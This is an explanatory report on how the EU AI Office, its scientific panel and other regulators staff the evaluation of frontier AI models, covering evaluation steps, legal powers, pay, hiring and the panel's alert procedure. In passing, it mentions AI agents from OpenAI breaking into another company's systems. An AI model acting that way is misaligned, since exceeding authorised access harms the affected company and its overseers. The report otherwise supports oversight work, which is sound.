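# How new AI regulators staff themselves: expert panels, outside safety firms and competition with the laboratories for talent

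## What it takes to check a frontier AI model, and three ways to staff the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and several governments now run offices that test the models or supervise the companies. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST.

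All of these offices face the same staffing problem, because the people best able to judge frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them. Industry produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, and developers increasingly withhold the training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts of the most capable ones. Much of the relevant knowledge is therefore hard to gain outside those companies. Stanford HAI also reports that about 65% of the people who finished an AI doctorate in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry (63% in the accompanying chart) and about 2% went into government.

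Doctorates are a crude proxy, since plenty of good evaluators have none, but pay suggests the same conclusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and at $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies, excluding any shares. The company figures are rough because they come from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, but the lowest is still more than twice the AI Office's highest.

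### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. An office that wants to know whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon has seven steps to complete: choosing the danger, obtaining access, building the tasks, eliciting the model's abilities, running the test, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do about them.

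"Biological weapons" is too broad a danger to test. The office has to specify which user it worries about (a novice or a trained microbiologist), which part of the work the model might make easier, and what that person could already do with a search engine and a library. Making these choices requires biosecurity specialists, some of them with access to intelligence, but very little knowledge of machine learning. The choices also determine what any later result can mean. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to set an evaluation's framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it, from the smaller authority to contribute tasks to a framework set by someone else.

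Access means what the evaluator may see or use: the public product, a version without safeguards, internal documents, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A public product will probably refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, so testing it measures the refusals more than the knowledge behind them, and a user who gets around the refusals gets that knowledge. Evaluators need lawyers to obtain deeper access and security engineers to keep it safe. They also have secrets to protect, because a company that can read the test questions learns what the government is worried about and could train its next model to do well on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially badly.

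Nobody can test the dangerous task itself, so evaluators use substitutes. These might be exam questions from working biologists, written plans for experts to mark, or harmless laboratory exercises that need similar skills. A more demanding design is the human uplift test, in which one group of volunteers works with the model, another works without it, and the evaluators compare the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes this as the only mechanism that measures what a model adds to what a user could already achieve, and found it in only two places in its sample: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations. Building the tasks requires biologists and people who know how to design an experiment. The main weakness is that a substitute may not reflect the danger well, since a model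 with excellent exam marks may still be little help at a laboratory bench.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, extra tools or further training. It needs machine-learning engineers with recent experience of similar models, which is the experience laboratories pay for. Weak elicitation is also hard to spot afterwards, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. An office short of engineers will therefore tend to judge models less capable, and so safer, than they are.

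Running the test is mostly software engineering. Staff have to keep records, find secure computing power, and repeat each task many times because a model's answers vary. Delays in finding computing power can hold up the rest of the work. *Regulating AI Agents* found in March 2026 that the AI Office's strategy for obtaining it was still unclear.

Someone then has to interpret the results. If the volunteers with the model did somewhat better than the others, a statistician can judge whether chance explains the gap, and a biologist can judge whether it matters for a real attack. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that many evaluations stop at a capability score and never establish how the capability relates to the risk. The scoring also needs checking. Adan and colleagues note that in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several government institutes, the automated judges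 were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Different bodies can take different steps, as in that same joint test. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record does not show it running any model. Adan and colleagues give the EU AI Office as an example of the opposite, a body that runs tests others designed. Their evidence comes from documents, so a missing record doesn't prove that Kenya's institute ran nothing, and either body may have chosen its role. But an institute that takes only some of the steps may be unable to repeat the test alone when the next model comes out.

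There is no settled manual for this work, so a new office can't simply hire generalists and give them a procedure to follow. In a post on how to design and run third-party evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute offers its thinking as the start of a conversation and explicitly not as robust recommendations.

### The scientific judgement and the legal decision

The first six steps lead to a scientific judgement about what the model can do and how confident the evaluators are. The seventh, deciding what to do, is a legal act when a regulator takes it. An office can hand much of the science to outsiders, but in the EU it can't hand over the decision, because the AI Act gives the Commission the powers over providers (the Act's word for companies that develop models and put them on the market).

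Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the information it gathered was not enough to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. (The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.) Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

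Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access, sends misleading information or ignores a requested measure can be fined under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article gives outside experts any part in these decisions.

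Providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, under the Act's transitional provisions, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission plans to begin with technical dialogue rather than fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls such dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

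The Commission then adopted detailed rules on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). On paper, it may ask for source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators, which partly addresses the privacy problem described above. In urgent cases it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. A fine takes longer, because the provider first gets the Commission's preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them. The provider can also ask to see the file, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

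These safeguards mean the Commission needs technical experts on its own staff. If outside experts report that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the provider will reply with its own scientists, who know the model better than anyone. The Commission's staff then have to judge which side is right and defend that judgement in court. An office without such staff keeps its legal power but in practice depends on whoever wrote the report.

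### Employees, panels and contractors

Many governments have so far avoided the staffing problem by leaving the checking to the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that 90 of 136 provisions provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own model. A government office that wants its own assessment can employ experts, appoint a panel of outside scientists to advise it, or contract a firm to do the testing.

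A regulator's own employees can follow a company from one model to the next, keep secrets under staff rules, and see a case through to a decision. Critics usually object that governments can't recruit such people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) blames fixed pay scales and slow hiring, and treats both as reasons to doubt that a government regulator can do the job at all. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because governments can change their pay scales.

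A regulator can use a panel to recruit experts who would never take a civil service post, such as a professor who can give some days a year while keeping a university job. The EU has a scientific panel whose members can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. But panel members have other jobs, which limit their time and may tie them to the industry, and a panel can only advise.

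Contractors can set their own salaries. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, so it can compete with the laboratories for staff in a way the AI Office can't. The main worry is conflicts of interest. Outside evaluators often gain their experience by testing models for the laboratories, and a firm that hopes for more of that work has a reason to be lenient. The Commission's July 2026 rules require it to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management, staff and resources. If the Commission applies that test strictly, it could exclude some of the most experienced people.

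Secrecy may limit contracting as well. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, drew lessons from nine evaluation regimes in other industries, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to them the view that public auditors with security clearances should run the deep-access tests for critical risks. A biological weapons test would fall squarely in that group. (Some American state laws rely on private auditors instead.)

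### Capture, and knowledge that goes stale

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, describes how this can happen without bribery when firms offer regulators knowledge they lack, mixed with the firms' own interests. Adan and colleagues cite a related argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access to it, even if nobody censors them.

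The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates. A recruit from a laboratory brings knowledge that a regulator can hardly get elsewhere, but an official who hopes to join a laboratory may hesitate to anger it. Conflicts of interest can arise under all three arrangements, since employees may leave for a laboratory, panel members may consult for one, and contractors may have one as a client.

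An office could reduce these risks by hiring people early in their careers and keeping them away from the companies, but then their knowledge would become outdated. The Decoder reported in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* that AI models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. A benchmark score is only a rough measure of ability, since a model may have been trained on similar problems, but once models score near the maximum, the test can no longer be used to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. An evaluator who relied on that benchmark would have needed a new test within about a year, so an office has to keep its experts working with current models.

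The same questions apply to every office, panel and firm in the cases that follow:

- Who does the work, and which of the seven steps do they take?
- Who pays them?
- What can they see, and can the company refuse to show it?
- How fast can they act once a new model or an incident appears?
- Whom else do they work for, or hope to work for?
- Who decides what happens after the result, and can that person judge the evidence?

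## The EU AI Office: hiring its own experts under Commission staff rules

The AI Office hires employees under the same staff rules as the rest of the European Commission. These rules limit who may apply, what the office can pay and how long most recruits can stay.

### How many people work there

When the Commission set up the office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Euronews, 2024). Reaching 140 took about two years. The office had 100 staff in May 2025 and hoped to have 140 by the end of that year, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). By autumn it had more than 125 and wanted another 35 before the new year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

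The office missed that target. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the latest full count, 145, which came from a Commission official at the end of July.

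Only about half of those people work in the two main enforcement units. The official counted 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit, which deals with the most capable models. The remaining 73 belong to four other teams. When the office launched, Euronews listed robotics, innovation and AI for societal good among its tasks, and none of these three involves checking frontier models.

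The safety unit has roughly 40 staff, and its size barely changed over the summer in which the office gained its enforcement powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 on 28 July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave 37. In late September the New York Times reported about 40, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The counts may differ because they were taken on different days, or because some included temporary staff and people about to start.

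Soares reported on 30 July that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the office. The Commission was also advertising about 40 contract posts there for 2027. Both sets of posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Some reports made the office appear to be growing much faster than it was. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), published on 31 July after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, said that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people.

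The 38 posts and the 40 posts are probably the same ones, so adding them together would count most of the new staff twice. Both sets are for enforcement, the numbers nearly match, and the money would come through the same budget procedure. Nobody could have started in the advertised posts by 31 July, because applications stayed open until 8 September.

The Commission calculated the 38 mainly for the work of supervising many more AI products, rather than for evaluating models. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that gave the AI Office more work under the AI Act. The office now supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that these extra duties would cost about €7.7 million in 2027 and need 53 full-time staff, of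 whom it could move 15 from other work and would have to hire 38. Some of the recruits may well test models, since the advertised jobs include that work.

### From application form to first day

The European Commission's call for the 2027 posts, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. All would be contract agents, meaning employees on fixed-term contracts outside the permanent civil service.

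Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. For example, a Polish machine-learning engineer who speaks Polish and English and has spent three years testing language models for a company in London could apply, but a British colleague with the same experience and no EU citizenship could not.

She first fills in an online form before noon on 8 September 2026 and chooses the technology specialist profile. This broad profile includes people who test models for dangerous abilities, security specialists who know how to protect model weights, and experts who combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. She also has to register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions, because the Commission will select only people in EPSO's database.

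The Commission stores her form with the others and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. If she is among the best matches, it may invite her to an interview, to EPSO's CAST test (a computer-based multiple-choice exam for contract staff), or to both. She needs to pass the test before the Commission can hire her, but passing doesn't entitle her to a job.

An applicant will have waited four months from the form's deadline if a post opens in January 2027, or about a year if it opens in the autumn. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

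If she gets an offer, she provides character references, satisfies the rules on conflicts of interest (shares in a former employer could be a problem) and moves to Brussels. Her first contract lasts one year, and the Commission may extend it to a total of up to six years. Her work might include building benchmarks, running evaluations and investigating a company alongside lawyers.

A pool of applicants lets the office fill a vacancy from people who have already expressed interest. The office has also recruited in groups, and Transformer reports that two rounds in March and July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. But Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that hiring took several months and that some people had accepted other jobs in the meantime. He did not say how many candidates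 the office had lost. His institute wants a stronger AI Office and is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

The citizenship requirement probably excludes more people than the language requirement, because many of those with experience of frontier models are American, British or Chinese. EU rules allow the institutions to employ other nationals under certain conditions, but the Commission has reason to be cautious. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and Kroet recalls that she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

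There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among the EU citizens hired. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he didn't think any hard rule required this and that it was more likely an unspoken political wish. It could still slow a search for specialists when few people are suitable. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, described the pool of AI talent with European nationality as very small.

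### Pay

The 2026 call gives no salary. Job postings that Transformer found in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, close to the range in *Regulating AI Agents*. EU staff also pay very little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but couldn't compete with what AI experts earn.

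Commission officials pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the advertised salaries suggest. *Regulating AI Agents* gives a laboratory salary range of $241,000 to $422,000. Even if laboratory employees lost 45% of that to tax and officials paid none, which is generous to the Commission, someone at the bottom of the laboratory range would take home about $133,000, compared with $120,000 for someone at the top of the Commission's range.

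That comparison uses the Commission's highest pay and the laboratories' lowest. In the middle of each range, the laboratory employee would take home about $182,000, plus any shares in the company, and the official about $88,000. Our engineer might accept half the income for work she cares about, but an office that has to fill dozens of posts can't count on every candidate doing the same.

Reports of laboratory pay often mix these offers with much larger ones. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The AI Office needs engineers who can build a test and get a model to show its full ability, and their realistic alternative is a salary of several hundred thousand dollars plus shares. The Office competes with seven-figure pay when it hires the few scientists who might lead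 the technical work, but it doesn't need the handful of researchers who are offered the largest packages.

The Commission can do little to raise an offer for an especially good candidate because, as Baneth pointed out, its pay scales are rigid. Other public employers have found ways around similar limits. AISI, for example, pays more than typical civil service posts. Reuters reported in 2024 that EU bodies were offering AI specialists about $65,000, while the US Department of Homeland Security advertised similar work at $143,000. It also reported that Italy's data protection authority tried to hire four AI experts, and a dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues.

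### What else a candidate gives up

Contract length may worry some candidates as much as pay. Our engineer would leave a permanent job and move to another country for one guaranteed year of work. If she started in 2027 and the Commission renewed her contract every time, she would still have to leave by 2033 or get a different kind of post. By then she would know the companies and the enforcement procedure well, and a laboratory would be an obvious next employer.

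In the article that tportal summarised, Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain, argued that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay. Fixed terms have some merit, because knowledge of frontier models becomes outdated quickly and new recruits bring recent experience, but a six-year limit also removes people who have kept up.

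She might also find it hard to build a reputation. According to tportal, the Commission doesn't name most of the specialists who will carry out investigations, following its usual practice for lower-ranking officials. A researcher's next job often depends on published work, and an evaluator in Brussels will learn much about a company's model that she can't publish. Most laboratory research is secret too, but laboratories compensate their staff for this with money and computing power, and in March 2026 the AI Office had no clear plan for obtaining computing power.

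The office's location in Brussels also makes hiring harder. Pal told Transformer that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States, or settle in places such as London, Paris or Amsterdam, where they can change employers without moving house. An engineer who moved to Brussels would have far fewer alternatives if she disliked the work or lost her contract.

An AI Office evaluator may get legally backed access to models from all the laboratories, whereas an employee of one laboratory rarely sees inside its competitors. Some people find this attractive enough to join. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, as the safety unit's first member, followed by Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

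The office has also lost staff. At least two moved to AISI during 2025, according to Transformer's reading of public LinkedIn profiles. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, according to tportal. These cases are too few to calculate a turnover rate, but in a unit of about 40 people, losing one experienced evaluator can leave nobody who knows a particular kind of test.

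### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The office began work without a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, who is responsible for the scientific quality of its work on general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that no announcement was expected before that summer. The safety unit had no permanent head until the end of 2025, and the adviser's post stayed empty until the summer of 2026.

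The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected strongly in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist, and argued that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit everyone else, because good researchers want to work for someone they respect. They also pointed out that the British and American institutes had hired former researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

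The Commission opened the post to outsiders in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it still hadn't chosen anyone in May 2025. A senior official told Kroet that the process was continuing. Low pay may have put off some candidates, but it can't fully explain the delay, given the number of applications. The Commission also told Kroet that it preferred a European for the job, which would have reduced the number of eligible candidates.

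Meanwhile Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, was also running its safety unit when the office published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and the first duties for providers came into force. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the unit would finally have a permanent head.

Delescluse is a career official with two decades of experience in digital policy, including telecommunications and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. His appointment makes some sense because the unit must now run legal investigations and he knows how the Commission reaches decisions. He can rely on specialists such as Möller for the technical side. But his staff and a company will sometimes interpret a test differently, and he will then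 depend heavily on his staff's advice to choose between them. Specialists may also conclude that the Commission prefers career officials for its management jobs.

The scientific post went to an outsider, Alessandro Abate. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor of verification and control, a field concerned with showing that a system will behave as intended. He works on systems with an element of chance, including autonomous systems and AI. His appointment largely answers the objection from Petropoulos and Reddel about an internal appointment, although verification is a different skill from drawing hidden abilities out of a language model. The European Commission also lists Abate as a member of the scientific panel that advises the office.

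### How many people would be enough

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff between them. The official counted 72 in July 2026. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 112 people, some of whom will supervise chatbots and online platforms under the Omnibus.

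A larger budget would help the AI Office, though less than it might under more flexible rules. According to Transformer, the Centre for Future Generations put the office's budget at €46.5 million. That is less than half of what AISI started with. More money would fund more posts, but under the present pay scales the office could still offer each candidate only the same pay.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the office work on enforcement, and that they should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. Her figure probably covers just one of the two units. The suggestion seems sensible with so few staff, but a smaller or less well-known provider could release a dangerous model while staff were focused on the others.

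After revelations about Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the member of parliament who questioned Virkkunen asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the department was also supported by the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos.

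That is a fair answer as far as hacking is concerned. Forty people with the right skills can test a model better than 200 without them, and cybersecurity specialists are well placed to judge whether a model can break into a network. They are much less well placed to judge whether it can help someone produce a virus. The safety unit has to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If 25 of its members are technical specialists and they divide their time evenly among these four areas, each area gets about six people to follow every major provider. (The 25 is only a guess, based on Virkkunen's word "majority".)

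The AI Office's total of 145 staff includes people who promote robotics. A better measure would be how many employees have evaluated a frontier model before, and in which areas. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that the British and American institutes treated recruits' experience at frontier companies as a key performance indicator. The office's computing power and the number of evaluations it has completed would also be more informative than its headcount.

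The office's staff opened inquiries quickly in the first months of enforcement. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents.

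Requests like these require good lawyers and someone who knows what to ask, but the company does most of the work of answering. Checking whether the answers are true is harder. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in the same issue, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with its own evaluations where necessary.

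## The EU scientific panel: sixty outside experts who can raise an alert

The AI Office also takes advice from 60 outside scientists who keep their own jobs. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for this scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel mostly answers questions from the office, but it can also send an unprompted formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert.

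### Who the members are and what they do

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include testing models, assessing risks, measuring the computing power used in training, and the risk that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. It keeps a reserve list of suitable applicants in case someone leaves.

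Most of the panel's work concerns general-purpose models. It helps the AI Office develop tests, advises it on which models belong in the systemic-risk category, and warns it about dangerous ones. It can also help national market surveillance authorities, which check AI products in their own countries, if the office agrees that they need the help. Members can therefore contribute to several steps of an evaluation, such as choosing which danger to test for, designing the tasks and interpreting the results. The panel doesn't test models itself, but the Commission may appoint one of its members to carry out an evaluation.

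The European Commission had to fill the 60 places under nationality quotas. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) gets at least one expert if a suitable person applies, and none gets more than three. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of these countries. The Commission's list of members has 49 nationals of these countries and 11 people from elsewhere, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI. Every EU country has at least one member, as do Norway and Iceland, and seven countries have three.

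These quotas restrict the choice less than they seem to, because they are based on nationality, not place of work. Of the three Italian members, only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. The other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. Unlike the AI Office's contract posts, places on the panel can go to British, American or Chinese experts, and members don't have to move.

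The quotas also don't prevent members from coming from the same institution. The panel's Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge reports that two other panel members work at the centre and two more used to. All five have different nationalities. This overlap may be reasonable if the centre trains many people who know how to evaluate AI, but the panel's views could be less varied than its members' nationalities suggest.

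The Commission took almost a year to choose the members. It accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026.

The delay probably did little harm to enforcement, because the Commission couldn't use its powers over providers until that August. But the office didn't have the panel's advice on how to test models while it prepared to use those powers.

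### How much the AI Office controls

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, and it must agree to the panel's rules of procedure before the panel can adopt them. The panel recommends its own chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them.

The Commission also decides which members work on each task, after consulting the chair. It may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. Members can say they are interested, and the Commission considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns.

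The office that receives the advice therefore has a lot of influence over who writes it. This is reasonable for routine work, since 60 part-time experts need someone to organise them and the office knows which questions it needs answered. It could become a problem if members wanted to pursue a risk that was politically awkward or that the office thought minor. The panel's main protection is its right to send an alert, because members can start one at any time.

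### An alert, step by step

The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second kind of alert might concern a model that was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations but turned out to be as capable as larger ones.

Suppose a member reads a company's published test results in early 2027 and concludes that its new model gives novices real help with growing a dangerous virus. She can start preparing an alert without the Commission's approval. The alert must include a contact point at the company, the relevant facts, and her reasons for suspecting a risk. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 members, must then support it.

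The majority is of all members, not just those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 40 people took part, the 31 votes needed would be more than three-quarters of them. She would also have to persuade people from other fields. Quattrociocchi, for example, is known for research on disinformation, and he told Key4biz that a central problem was how to define and measure the reliability of AI systems that people delegate tasks to. He may be able to judge an argument about viruses, but he would probably rely on the panel's biosecurity specialists for much of it.

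The regulation lets the panel's rules of procedure include a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this for alerts, it could reach a majority more easily and save time in an emergency. But an alert could then pass even if most members had never read it, which would give the office less reason to take it seriously.

If the panel sends its alert through the office's secure system on Monday 1 March 2027, the office has two weeks, until 15 March, to decide whether to use its powers, for instance by requesting information from the company or evaluating the model. It doesn't have to finish an investigation by then.

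The two-week period starts only when the office has a complete file. If the office asked for more evidence on 12 March and the panel supplied it on 2 April, the new deadline would be 16 April. The regulation sets no limit on the number of such requests, so an office that wanted to avoid a decision could keep asking. Delays are more likely to happen because alerts based on public documents will often lack the evidence the office needs to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers.

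If the office decides to act, it first informs the board of member-state representatives, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise, the office closes the alert. An alert can also lead the Commission to place a model in the systemic-risk category, which gives its provider extra duties.

The European Commission's regulation requires the office to give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for help, but not when it closes an alert. This is odd, because ignoring a warning from a majority of the panel is much more serious than refusing it documents.

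The AI Office can open an inquiry without an alert, so an alert gives it no new power to investigate. An alert mainly forces the office to make a decision. Officials who are unsure about a model can usually wait for more information, but after an alert they have to act, close the file or ask the panel for something specific. A warning from experts the Commission chose would also be hard to explain away if the model later caused harm.

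This pressure would be greater if the public knew about the alert, but the public might not find out. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation doesn't name alerts among the documents to publish. Members must also keep confidential any information covered by those exceptions that they learn through the panel, so a member who disagreed with the office's decision could criticise it in general terms but couldn't release the evidence.

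### Getting information from a company

The member in this example worked from published results. She would probably learn more from the company's internal documents, but the panel has to go through the AI Office to get them.

Only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least a third of the members, 20 of the 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that she can't do her task without the information and that she is asking for no more than she needs. Once the request is complete, the office has two weeks to accept or refuse it, taking account of the company's trade secrets. If it accepts, it may prepare a formal request under Article 91, which the Commission sends to the company.

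Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the company's reply, through a secure system and for a limited time. Before the office gives them access, the rapporteur must declare that she will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how she will protect it. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

Companies have good reason to want these limits. Details of how a frontier model works are valuable to competitors, and it would be hard to protect them on the computers of 60 people at dozens of institutions. But if the three readers found evidence that a company had understated a danger, they would need 28 more votes to raise an alert, from colleagues who couldn't see that evidence. The regulation doesn't specify how much the three may tell the others. One solution would be for the office to clear a summary that all members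 could read before voting.

A member who starts an alert becomes its rapporteur only if the European Commission appoints her. The Commission's call for members allows for rapporteurs on alerts but doesn't guarantee them. Without a rapporteur, the panel can't ask for the company's documents, so the member might have to write the alert from public sources. The office could then send it back for lacking evidence that only the company has.

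She has one other way to gather evidence. If at least three members ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. A hearing could be useful when outside experts disagree, for example about how much a chatbot adds to what a novice could learn from textbooks. It would be less useful for finding out what a company knows, because the conclusions of hearings are public and the regulation gives the panel no power to make anyone attend.

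### Pay

Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission pays members a fee for serving as a rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office requested, but not for attending meetings, reading other members' files or voting. It also covers travel costs and, where the secretariat thinks it appropriate, living costs, as far as its budget allows.

Alerts that members start on their own initiative therefore seem to be unpaid, since the office didn't request them. The office could make an exception by asking a member to continue work she had already started and paying her from then on, because warning it about risks is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68. But she would then need help from the same office that has to rule on her alert. The three members who advise the Commission after a successful alert have a better claim to a fee, because by then the office wants the work done.

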